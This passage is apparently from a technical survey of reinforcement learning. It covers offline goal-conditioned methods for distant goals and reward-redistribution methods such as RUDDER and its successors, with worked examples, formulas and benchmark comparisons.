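The pursuit model omits value functions because subtracting a value estimate from the return, as many policy-gradient methods do, does not change the average update. This argument does not apply to bootstrapping methods such as Q-learning, where errors pass through more estimates when the task is longer. The model cannot show how much damage those errors do.

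## Distant goals learned from recorded data: good near the goal, poor far from it

The pursuit model leaves out value functions, but an agent that learns from recordings usually relies on them. In offline goal-conditioned learning, the agent gets a fixed collection of recorded states and actions, without rewards, and cannot try actions itself. It must learn a policy that can reach any state in the recordings from any other. The training program creates the rewards by goal relabelling, giving 0 at the chosen goal and −1 at every other step.

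An agent that acts in its environment while learning corrects some of its mistakes, because it tries actions it has overrated and gets poor results. An offline agent learns only from recorded data, so it never sees those results and the mistakes stay in its estimates.

Most of the experiments below use OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks from 2024. In the mazes, a point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid robot must reach a given place. In the cube tasks, a robot arm moves blocks to given positions, and in the puzzle tasks it presses buttons to solve the grid puzzle Lights Out. The "scene" task combines a cube, buttons, a drawer and a window. The recordings come from scripts that wander through the maze or move cubes at random, so the agent usually has to combine pieces of several recordings. A standard dataset has about a million steps, and the longest tasks take up to 2,000 steps. Each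 score is the success rate over five test goals.

### An error of ten per cent

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses an agent on a line to show why distant goals are hard. The agent is T steps from the goal and can move one step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the true value of a state is minus its distance to the goal. One step changes the value by 1, so the neighbour nearer the goal always has a value 2 higher than the other neighbour.

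Each state's learned value is its true value times (1 + σz), where z is drawn independently for each state from the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the typical error is half a step at distance 5 and 50 steps at distance 500. The noise therefore grows with distance while the action gap stays constant, unlike in the first section's corridor, where the noise was constant and the gap shrank.

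The difference between the two neighbours' estimates has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of σ√(2T² + 2). The better neighbour therefore looks worse with probability

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for σ = 0.1. A later paragraph explains the last column.

| Steps to goal | Typical error in a value | Better neighbour looks worse | Wrong move with a subgoal |
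|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3% | almost never |
| 50 | 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 50 | 49% | 39% |

At 500 steps from the goal, the agent chooses the better action barely more often than chance. The errors also don't average out over repeated visits, because the estimates no longer change after training. If the estimates favour a step forward at distance 50 and a step back at distance 49, an agent that always follows them will alternate between the two states forever.

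Discounting would make this slightly worse. At γ = 0.99, the better neighbour would look worse 41% of the time at distance 50, because discounting also shrinks the gap between the neighbours.

Park and colleagues checked the assumption about noise in mazes that the agent saw as images. The spread of the learned values did generally increase with distance. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy, tested in mazes it had not trained on, chose the correct action 60% of the time over all goals, but only 48% for goals at least 50 steps away.

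### Why the errors grow

If the errors on the line were the same size everywhere, the agent would choose equally well at every distance, so the argument depends on why they grow with distance from the goal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) points to bootstrapping, in which each estimate inherits errors from the estimate for the next state.

They isolated this effect in a task they call a combination lock. Any wrong action sends the agent back to the start, as in the earlier row of 21 cells. The recorded data covered every state and action evenly, so the learner did not have to find the goal by exploring.

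The researchers compared a standard deep Q-network, which learns each value from the estimated value of the next state, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. In a lock with 512 states, the standard method needs about 500 updates to carry the goal's value back to the start, while the 64-step version needs about 8. If each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the starting value would be off by about 5 with the standard method and 0.08 with the 64-step version.

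In the experiment, both networks matched their own training targets about equally well. But the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues tested whether more data reduces these errors, using four of the hardest OGBench tasks: moving eight cubes, solving a 20-button puzzle, solving a 24-button puzzle, and guiding a humanoid through the giant maze. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion steps. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and left out test goals that the recordings might not cover.

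They trained four standard methods, including one that only imitates the recorded behaviour. All four failed completely on the eight-cube task, even with a billion steps, and their performance on the other three tasks often levelled off far below 100%. They also tried a network 35 times as large, with 591 million parameters, for the method that had done best on smaller versions of the tasks. The larger network took eight days to train and did better on some tasks, but it still could not move the eight cubes.

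The recordings were probably not the cause, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects when they learned from recordings made by the same scripts.

Reducing the number of updates between the goal and a distant state helped on many tasks, with the same network and data. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on others, including the eight-cube task, even when both levels only imitated the recordings. The researchers then combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. It generates several possible subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered them all.

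Multi-step updates, which add up recorded rewards over many steps, credit an action with whatever the recorded agent did next, so they rely on short stretches of the recordings being close to optimal. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a puzzle of 16 buttons. Multi-step updates raised the success rate of a standard method, GCIQL, from 26% to 46% with fairly skilled recordings, but lowered it from 29% to 0% with much poorer ones.

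### Subgoals that are easier to compare

HIQL, the method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a single value function but uses it twice. A high-level policy picks a subgoal k steps away, and a low-level policy picks the action that leads toward it. Both learn by weighted imitation. The high-level policy copies the states that recordings reached k steps later, with a weight of

exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]),

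where g is the goal and β sets how strongly the weights favour progress. The low-level policy copies single actions in the same way, with the subgoal in place of g.

On the line, the high-level policy compares states k steps to either side, whose values differ by 2k instead of 2. The low-level policy still compares neighbours, but for a subgoal only k steps away, where the noise is small. The last column of the table uses subgoals 2, 7 and 22 steps away. At distance 50, the agent now moves the wrong way 5% of the time instead of 39%. At distance 500, it still does so 39% of the time, because 22 steps is a long way for the low-level policy and the goal is about 23 times as far away as the subgoal. A third level would reduce this to about 11%. The 2025 experiments also used only two levels, and the researchers list how to add more in a simple way as an open question.

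In the "ultra" ant maze of an older benchmark, HIQL succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 22% for a flat policy trained on the same kind of values. Its accuracy for distant goals in the image-based mazes was 60%, up from 48%.

HIQL leaves the reward unchanged, so it does not change which policy is best. But it learns its value function from states without actions, and treats every recorded outcome as one the agent could have chosen. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates values when outcomes are partly random.

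In 2025, Ahn and colleagues introduced option-aware values (OTA) to improve the high-level value estimates. Each update to the value function spans several actions instead of one, so fewer updates separate a distant state from the goal. The high-level policy still selects subgoals by value. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OTA raised the success rate in the giant humanoid maze to 81%, from 5% with HIQL.

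Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' own method, DSP, removes the value comparison from the choice of subgoal. A generative model learns which states tend to occur k steps later in the recordings, both in general and when the recording goes on to reach a given goal. When the agent acts, the model exaggerates the difference between the two. It samples a subgoal w with a probability proportional to

p(w | s) · [p(w | s, g) / p(w | s)]^ω,

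where ω is the strength of the guidance. If a state occurs twice as often on the way to the goal as it does in general, ω = 3 multiplies its weight by 8.

On the line, let p be the chance that the low-level policy moves away from its subgoal and ε the chance that the subgoal is on the wrong side. The agent then moves the wrong way with probability

p + (1 − 2p)ε.

The same formula holds for HIQL, where ε is the chance that the values point to the wrong subgoal. At distance 500 with k = 22, this chance is 27%. DSP is better on the line if it generates subgoals on the wrong side less often than that. It may not be, because the generator may also get worse with distance. DSP also doesn't avoid values entirely. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio in square brackets equals the value of a subgoal relative to the average subgoal, under the recorded behaviour.

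DSP's success rate depends heavily on the guidance strength ω. In the giant ant maze, it was 46% with ω = 1, 69% with ω = 3 and 27% with ω = 10. Strong guidance produced more subgoals that the low-level policy could not reach. Averaged over 18 tasks, DSP scored 61%, OTA 51% and HIQL 36%, but OTA was clearly better than DSP in the giant mazes for the point and the humanoid.

### Rewards that arrive sooner

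Other researchers keep a single flat policy and change the reward. Occupancy Reward Shaping (ORS) starts from the states that the recorded behaviour visits after taking action a in state s, with sooner visits counting more. The reward is minus the average squared straight-line distance between these states s⁺ and the goal:

r(s, a, g) = −E‖s⁺ − g‖².

This is close to the −d² reward that kept the mouse in dead ends, except that it averages over the future. In the dead end at distance 3 from the cheese, with γ = 0.9, staying was worth −90 under −d² and walking out −104. If the recordings lead from there to the cheese, staying is worth −103 under the averaged reward and walking out −32, because the reward at each step on the way out now includes the small distances that follow. The effect would be weaker if the recordings wandered off in many directions.

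Venugopal and colleagues trained GCIQL with this reward on 13 OGBench datasets. The average success rate rose from 20.0% with the goal reward to 44.2%. It rose from 0% to 56% in the giant ant maze and from 7% to 37% on the three-cube task. Using plain straight-line distance as the reward did worse than using the goal reward alone, so the information about future states seems essential.

They also prove that the new reward has the same optimal policy as the goal reward, but only under four conditions. Every action must have a fixed outcome, and every state must have an action that brings the agent one step closer to the goal. The straight-line distance must increase with the number of steps to the goal. If two agents follow the recorded behaviour for one step, the one that started closer to the goal must not end up farther from it than the other.

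A maze wall can break the third condition. In the U-shaped maze, the start is closer to the goal in a straight line than the bottom corners are, but farther from it along the path. So the guarantee doesn't cover many of the mazes in which ORS did well. Potential-based shaping has no such condition. The program also learns an approximation based on an upper bound for the average distance, rather than the exact quantity in the proof.

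*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) makes a smaller change with a method called RSIQL. RSIQL first learns a separate value function and keeps it fixed. For each recorded step, it compares the value of the current state with the value of the state 25 steps later. If the value rises by more than a threshold, RSIQL removes the penalty for that step, changing the reward from −1 to 0.

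Which steps the program removes penalties from matters more than how many. The average success rate on three tasks was 38.8% without the change, 38.8% when the program removed penalties at random, 41.9% when it removed them wherever a state 25 steps later existed, and 72.6% when it used the progress test.

The test may rarely apply far from the goal, though. The threshold is 0.6 × (1 − γ²⁵)/(1 − γ). If the values are exact, a recording that heads straight for the goal from distance d raises the value by γ^(d−25) × (1 − γ²⁵)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, even such a recording passes only within about 76 steps of the goal. A higher discount factor would extend this range, and errors in the values could lengthen or shorten it.

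The method may not preserve the optimal policy, and Zhang does not claim that it does. If one route to the goal takes 10 steps and another takes 30, but the program has removed the penalties only on the longer one, the longer route has the higher return. The same step can also carry a penalty of 1 in one recording and no penalty in another, depending on what the recorded agent did over the next 25 steps.

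Over 18 OGBench tasks, RSIQL averaged 51.9%, compared with 20.0% for GCIQL. Zhang reports an average of 48.3% for HIQL, which includes 16% in the giant ant maze. The papers on ORS and DSP report 72% and 58% for HIQL in that maze. With either of those figures, HIQL's average would be about 51%, almost the same as RSIQL's.

The table compares the methods on three tasks. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

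| Method | Giant ant maze | Two cubes | Scene | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL, goal reward only | 0% | 40% | 51% | none |
| HIQL | 58% | 4% | 37% | none, reward unchanged |
| OTA | 68% | 2% | 23% | none, reward unchanged |
| DSP | 69% | 31% | 63% | none, reward unchanged |
| ORS | 56% | 45% | 80% | none under four conditions |
| RSIQL | 20% | 47% | 66% | may change it |

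HIQL and OTA do well in the maze but score lower than the flat policy on the two manipulation tasks. The methods that change the reward have the opposite strengths. RSIQL's low score in the giant maze is consistent with the limited range of its progress test.

### A reward that is flat at the goal

A learned reward can also guide an agent well far from the goal but fail next to it. Suppose we calculate the ORS reward with γ = 0.99 from recordings of random walks on the line. The average future state is then 100 steps ahead, and a random walk's mean squared displacement after 100 steps is about 100. The reward for moving to a state at distance d from the goal is therefore about −(d² + 100).

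Moving from distance 11 to distance 10 raises this reward from −221 to −200. Moving from distance 1 onto the goal raises it only from −101 to −100. A network whose predictions are off by 1% can rank the first pair correctly but not the second. An agent that follows these predictions can reach the room containing the goal but fail to settle on the goal, because the predicted reward is nearly the same everywhere around it.

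More accurate predictions or an additional reward for the goal itself would help. A subgoal hierarchy would not help, because the last subgoal is the goal and the agent would still have to distinguish it from nearby states.

### When distant goals spoil near ones

HIQL and DSP both assume that a policy can act well when given a nearby subgoal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that whether it can depends on which goals it was trained on. They used an oracle, a planner that always supplies a correct subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and changed only the training goals, keeping the test task and the distance to the subgoals the same.

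Policies trained on more distant goals did worse, even though they never had to reach a distant goal in the test. The decline was severe for policies that only imitated the recordings and milder for those that also learned from values, where its size depended on the learning method. The experiments covered tasks with two, three and four cubes, and the scene task.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much a goal reveals about the next action. The measure is the conditional mutual information

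I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G),

where H is the uncertainty about the action A, first when only the state S is known and then when the goal G is known too.

Suppose a robot arm in the recordings moves three cubes to fixed places in random order, and the action is the choice of which cube to move first. Without a goal, the three choices are equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the goal is the arrangement after one move, it identifies the first cube and removes all 1.58 bits. If the goal is the arrangement after two moves, either moved cube could have been first, so the goal removes 0.58 bits. If the goal is the arrangement after all three moves, it is the same for every order, so it removes no uncertainty.

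They prove that this information never increases as the goal moves further into the future, provided the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. It decreases whenever recordings that began with different actions later merge, and also when a recorded agent makes a mistake and corrects it.

An imitating policy learns to use the goal only as far as the goal helps predict the recorded action. A policy that also learns from values has another source of guidance. If the arm drops a cube and picks it up again, imitation copies the drop, while an accurate value function marks it as a delay. Zhou and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the trained policy π* can differ from β, the recorded behaviour averaged over all goals:

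E[D(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8α²) + I(A; G | S).

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. Δ is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions, and α sets how closely the policy follows the recordings. Imitation has only the second term. With a goal reward and discounting, the first term also shrinks for distant goals, because the action gap shrinks.

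The bound explains why a policy may ignore distant goals, but not why it would then ignore near ones. A table with a separate entry for each goal could ignore distant goals without affecting near ones, but a neural network shares its parameters between goals. To measure the effect of this sharing, the researchers calculated how strongly the chosen action responds to small changes in the goal and in the state. Training on distant goals made the policies respond less to the goal relative to the state, at every distance to the goal. Training with unrelated states as goals, which directly makes goals less informative, had a similar effect and lowered success for every method.

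Too little practice with near goals may also contribute. If the program picks goals evenly from the next 50 steps, a fifth of them are within 10 steps, but if it picks from the next 1,000 steps, only 1% are. Under both explanations, picking near goals more often than distant ones could preserve good performance even when some training goals are far away.

### Copying what a short-range policy responds to

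The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose starts from an existing method, SAW. It trains a teacher policy only on nearby subgoals, then trains a student to take the same actions when the student is given the distant goal instead. Their addition, Sobolev bootstrapping, also trains the student to respond to changes in the state as the teacher does. It penalises the squared difference

‖∂π(s, g)/∂s − ∂π_sub(s, w)/∂s‖²,

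where π is the student with goal g and π_sub the teacher with subgoal w. Each derivative describes how the action changes when something in the state changes slightly, such as the position of one cube. If the teacher responds only to the cube it is about to pick up, the student learns to do the same.

| Task | SAW | With Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 30% |
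| Four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| Moving one cube with two others present | 18% | 74% |
| Giant ant maze | 73% | 87% |

The large gain in moving one cube among three suggests that the original policy reacted to cubes irrelevant to its task. Penalising all responses to the state raised the three-cube score only from 4% to 5%, so the student has to learn which responses to keep. The new policies also responded more strongly to the goal, although the penalty doesn't include it.

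Part of the improvement in the mazes came from the teacher's smaller network. With networks of equal size, the score in the giant ant maze was 80% instead of 87%, while the three-cube score stayed at 30%. The gains with cubes depended on which method Sobolev bootstrapping was added to. With RIS, a related method that generates its own subgoals, it helped in most mazes but left the three-cube score at 3% and lowered the one-cube score from 81% to 59%. Sobolev bootstrapping also increases training time by about 60% on the four-cube task and nearly quadruples it in the giant humanoid maze.

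## Moving a late reward to the steps that earned it: RUDDER and its successors

Multi-step updates and eligibility traces help propagate a late reward back through an agent's value estimates. Reward redistribution instead gives the reward earlier, by dividing the episode's total among the steps estimated to be responsible for it. The agent then learns from these redistributed rewards. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, which trains a network to predict the final return from what has happened so far and rewards each step with the change in the prediction.

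The RUDDER paper compares the problem to repairing watches for sale. To decide whether a brand is worth repairing, the repairer must estimate future delivery costs, which also depend on the weather. Averaging over many sales would work, but slowly. If the repairer learns from past deliveries how much bad weather adds, they can estimate the costs that depend on the brand much sooner.

### Five steps and a key

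Suppose an agent enters a room, either takes a key or leaves it behind, walks for two steps and tries to open a chest. The undiscounted return is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The agent currently takes the key half the time, and the network's predictions are exact.

| Step | Key taken: prediction | Old reward | New reward | Key left: prediction | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
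| 1. Enter the room | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Take or leave the key | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3. Walk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Walk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Try the chest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 0 |

The first step earns 0.5 because the program counts up from 0. The choice at step 2 now earns 0.5 or −0.5 immediately, and both totals are unchanged. A one-step learner would need four successful episodes before any credit reached step 2 with the old rewards, but once the network has learned to predict, it needs only one episode with the new rewards.

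Redistribution helps more when chance affects the return. Suppose a coin toss at each of the last three steps adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the final return. The tosses have a combined standard deviation of about 1.7, while the key is worth only 1. A learner that averages whole returns needs about 300 episodes with the key to reduce the standard error to 0.1. If the network has learned how the tosses affect the return, it assigns their effect to the rewards for steps 3 to 5, and the reward at step 2 is still exactly 0.5 or −0.5.

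### Return-equivalence

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. The tasks are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every episode, as in the table. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the same.

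A real network's final prediction rarely matches the true return, so RUDDER adds the difference to the reward as a final correction. If the prediction ends at 0.8 and the episode returns 1, the agent receives another 0.2. The total reward therefore equals the true return, however inaccurate the network is.

Return-equivalence alone does not make a task easier to learn. Paying everything at the end is return-equivalent to the original task, because it is the original task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define an optimal redistribution as one that leaves an expected future reward of zero after every step. They prove that this requires the expected reward for step t to be

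Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q is the expected final return under the current policy. An exact prediction already includes everything the agent can expect, so its later changes must average out to zero. After entering the room, for instance, the agent will gain 0.5 or lose 0.5 with equal probability. The value of an action is then just its average immediate reward, and the learner can estimate it without bootstrapping or waiting for the end of the episode.

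Such a reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, with predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, and an action there raises the prediction to 0.8. The action earns 0.5 after the first route and 0.1 after the second. On average, the earlier prediction shifts the rewards for all actions in the state by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them.

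The ideal rewards also change with the policy. Once the agent nearly always takes the key, the prediction before step 2 is close to 1, so taking the key earns about 0 and leaving it earns about −1. The gap is still 1, but the network's predictions have to be updated as the policy changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because learning can settle on a worse one.

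### Finding the right step

RUDDER's network is an LSTM, whose memory cells carry information from one step to the next. It can store the fact that the agent picked up the key and keep its prediction unchanged until something else important happens. A network without memory has to predict the return from scratch at every state, and each small error would create a false reward.

Even an LSTM can credit the wrong step. If the state at the chest shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict success from that state and ignore the step where the agent took the key. The researchers call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive states, which show when the agent takes the key but not that it is still holding it. In the Atari games described below, they also train the network to predict the return at every step, which encourages it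 to register important events early.

### The original experiments

In a task called The Choice, the first action determines the expected return. The agent then moves randomly through states that add to or subtract from the final reward. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
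| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

In these figures, Monte Carlo's learning time grows a little faster than linearly with the delay, Q-learning's grows roughly as the delay to the power 1.4, and RUDDER's barely changes. RUDDER's advantage therefore grows with the delay, but more slowly than the exponential growth Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe.

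RUDDER was also compared with potential-based shaping on a grid task called Trace-Back. If the agent first moves up and then right, the second move gives a reward of −50, but the agent receives 150 at the end of the episode. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. All subsequent moves are random and don't affect the reward. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes to learn the task, while Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000. The best version of ordinary shaping needed about 170,000, and a variant in which the potential also depends on the action needed about 36,000.

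The researchers left Monte Carlo learning out of the Trace-Back comparison and acknowledge that it would solve the task very fast. The comparison therefore shows RUDDER's advantage over methods that pass information back step by step, but not over every simple alternative.

They also added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would still win at least 29 about a quarter of the time, so the final scores are weak evidence of a general benefit. The gains were considerable in four games the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In one of these, Bowling, the network moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins.

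To guard against poor predictions, the Atari program mixes the learning signals from the original and redistributed rewards. The weight on the redistributed signal falls to zero when the network's error reaches 20% of the largest return seen so far. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences, and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

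### Credit for a coincidence

An irrelevant event can earn a spurious reward if it happens to accompany success. Suppose the agent passed a lamp in most of its few successful episodes, so the network raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever the agent passes the lamp, and the agent earns 0.3 for doing so. If the agent then leaves without the key, later rewards add up to -0.8 and the episode's total is still 0.

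Whether this does harm depends on the learner. RUDDER's simplest variant assumes the redistribution is optimal and averages only the immediate rewards, so it would learn to visit the lamp and ignore the later loss. Variants that estimate the remaining future reward or use an ordinary learner such as PPO can recover from the mistake, but they have to propagate the later loss back to the lamp, which redistribution was meant to avoid. More varied episodes would also help, because the network would be trained on some in which the agent visits the lamp but fails.

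### Learning from ten demonstrations

A return model has nothing to learn if every episode fails, and in a hard task an agent may take an impractically long time to find its first success. In the Atari experiments, RUDDER did not use its network until it had stored at least 32 sequences and encountered different returns.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) starts from a few successful demonstrations and replaces RUDDER's LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. The method groups changes of state into events, such as gaining a log, and represents each demonstration as a sequence of events. It then lines up the sequences so that shared events fall into the same columns, leaving gaps in the other sequences where one demonstration has an extra event.

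Matching an event earns a score of 1/p, where p is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations. An event that makes up 2% of all events scores 50, while one that makes up 40% scores 2.5. Rare events that all the demonstrations share therefore count most. Each step the agent takes earns a reward proportional to the change in how well its episode so far matches the common pattern. A final correction again keeps the episode's total reward the same.

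Patil and colleagues first tested whether the program finds the right steps in a corridor with a key and a chest. They trained on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted an important step as detected if its reward was above the episode's average. Alignment detected 96% of these steps and the LSTM 46%. In two grid worlds with four and eight rooms, Align-RUDDER also needed significantly fewer episodes than RUDDER and three methods for learning from demonstrations when there were at most ten demonstrations.

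Align-RUDDER's hardest test was mining a diamond in Minecraft, with a reward only for the diamond. The method aligned ten human demonstrations and extracted 31 subtasks from them. The agent obtained a diamond in only 0.1% of attempts, but if the subtasks were equally difficult, that would require about 80% success on each. At 50%, it would obtain one diamond in about two billion attempts. The agent imitated the demonstrations of each subtask before it practised, so the result does not show how much reward redistribution contributed.

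Alignment fails if the demonstrations follow different strategies and share no events. The program then has no pattern to reward, and the final correction puts the whole reward back at the end. With far more than about 20 kinds of event, chance matches become hard to distinguish from meaningful ones, but merging events into fewer groups can hide the important ones. Alignment would also give a high score to a rare but useless habit that all ten players share.

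### Rewards that have to add up

Other successors learn a separate reward for each state-action pair. The simplest is uniform redistribution, which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng proposed in 2020. It gives each pair the average return of the past episodes that contain it, optionally divided by episode length. The method needs no return model, but it also credits steps in successful episodes that did not help earn the reward.

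In a task with a goal, this can recreate the bias toward nearby states. Suppose episodes last 50 steps, and 90% of those that reach the cell beside the goal succeed. A step in that cell then earns 0.9/50, or 0.018. Staying beside the goal forever is worth 1.8 at γ = 0.99, while entering it earns only 1/50, or 0.02. If the agent stays, its new failures lower the average for that cell, so the error should shrink as the program updates its data.

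A more selective approach fits the rewards by least squares. The program adjusts a network r̂(s, a) to minimise

(R − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²,

where R is the episode's return and the sum covers all its steps. The problem has far more unknowns than equations. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps supply 100 returns for up to 100,000 rewards, and many solutions would fit them without helping the agent.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, combine the two ideas. For each update, their method (RRD) picks K of the episode's T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K. Sampling was meant to save computation, but it also changes the solution. On average it adds a penalty of

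T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · [1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)],

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. The penalty favours spreading the reward evenly. With K = 1 the method becomes uniform redistribution, and with K = T the penalty disappears. At their default of K = 64 and T = 1,000, the factor after the variance is about 1.5% of its value at K = 1.

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots that had to walk, run or swim, with 30 runs per task. They withheld the usual reward at each step and gave the sum at the end of each episode. RRD generally learned faster than uniform redistribution and RUDDER and reached better policies. Removing the penalty made RRD do worse on most tasks, so the preference for even rewards seems to help. The researchers suggest that RUDDER did worse because returns are hard to predict far ahead and because it needs fresh episodes from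 the current policy.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because their returns are sums of rewards for single steps. They also have no goal that ends the episode, so they do not test whether the agent would linger near such a goal.

Returns do not always add up this way. Suppose a door opens only if exactly one of two switches is on, and the state at the second switch does not show what the agent did at the first. If the agent flips each switch half the time, flipping either one makes no difference on average. The best additive fit rewards flipping and not flipping equally, so the agent learns nothing from it. An LSTM can remember what the agent did at the first switch, so its prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1 at the second. An additive model could do the same if the state recorded the first choice.

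### Linking similar steps

*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) replaces the single predicted reward for each step with a probability distribution. A later version, *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), also links similar steps through a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. The similarity between two steps falls with the distance x between their states and actions, in proportion to exp(−x²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale learned from the data.

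To get a target for one step, the program subtracts the predicted rewards of all the other steps from the episode's return. The difference between this target and the step's own prediction is the error in the predicted total, which is the same for every step. The similarities between steps determine how the program divides this error. Suppose ten steps are identical, an eleventh is unlike any other, and the noise and signal variances are both 1. The weight on the error is 1/11 for each identical step and 1/2 for the unusual one. Picking up a key would thus receive a larger correction than another step of walking, but so would any irrelevant event that looks unusual.

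Xiao and Yu compared their method with uniform redistribution, RRD and a learner without redistribution on four robot tasks of the same kind. Their method did best on all four, with the largest gain for a running robot whose rewards change smoothly. Each result comes from only five runs, and they chose these four tasks because they considered some of the others unsuitable for modelling such similarities. The best formula for similarity also varied between tasks, and the one used in the main comparison was the worst of three for a walking robot. Computation is another limit, since fitting the model takes about eight times as much when an episode's length doubles.

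### Letting a language model explain the reward

All of these methods learn which steps matter from the task's own returns or demonstrations. The explanatory world models of Corcoll and colleagues, from October 2026, instead use a language model's prior knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads an episode's record, identifies the earlier events that explain each outcome, and gives each event a weight. A program then divides the reward among these events in proportion to their weights, however long ago they happened.

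The program can repeat the division, passing part of an event's share to the earlier events that explain it. In one Crafter episode, the agent received 4.00 at the end: 0.5 for collecting wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2.0 for stone. The first round moved the reward to these three achievements. The second moved part of it to earlier actions that had made them possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe, and the total stayed at 4.00. Collecting wood received the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8, because both the final reward and the later achievements depended on it.

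In the main Crafter experiment, the researchers used only one round and compared the method with LaRe, from *Latent Reward* (Qu et al., 2025). LaRe uses a language model to describe the aspects of each step that might matter, then learns from the returns how to score them. The two methods did about equally well in 150-step episodes, but in 1,000-step episodes the explanatory method earned about twice as much.

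The other controlled test was WordCraft, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. All methods solved tasks that required two combinations. When the target required three, PPO did little better than random play and LaRe barely learned, while the explanatory method came close to a version that used the game's true recipes. Corcoll and colleagues also report gains in recommending videos and other media. Some of those experiments used the explanations to block certain recommendations or to define a new reward, so not all of them test redistribution.

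Assigning credit from explanations requires no successful demonstrations and avoids the coincidental correlations a return model can learn. But a plausible explanation may still be wrong. Both games follow everyday logic (an axe needs wood), which language models handle well. In a game with arbitrary rules, the model could keep crediting actions that seem sensible but are irrelevant, and its explanations would not improve with the agent's experience unless someone supplied that experience to the model.

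The explanatory method also has nothing to divide when an episode earns no reward, so it gives 0 at every step. RUDDER gives −0.5 for leaving the key, so the agent learns from the failure. Within a successful episode, the explanatory method's shares all have the same sign as the reward, so the lowest share a harmful action can receive is 0.

### What redistribution and shaping keep fixed

Potential-based shaping keeps the original reward and adds bonuses whose discounted total depends only on the starting state. Redistribution replaces the original reward with rewards at other times that have the same undiscounted total. The table shows both methods applied to the key task without discounting. The potential is the expected return, and the language model's output mentions only the key.

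| Method | Enter | Take key | Each walking step | Open chest | Total with key | Total without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RUDDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Uniform redistribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Explanation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

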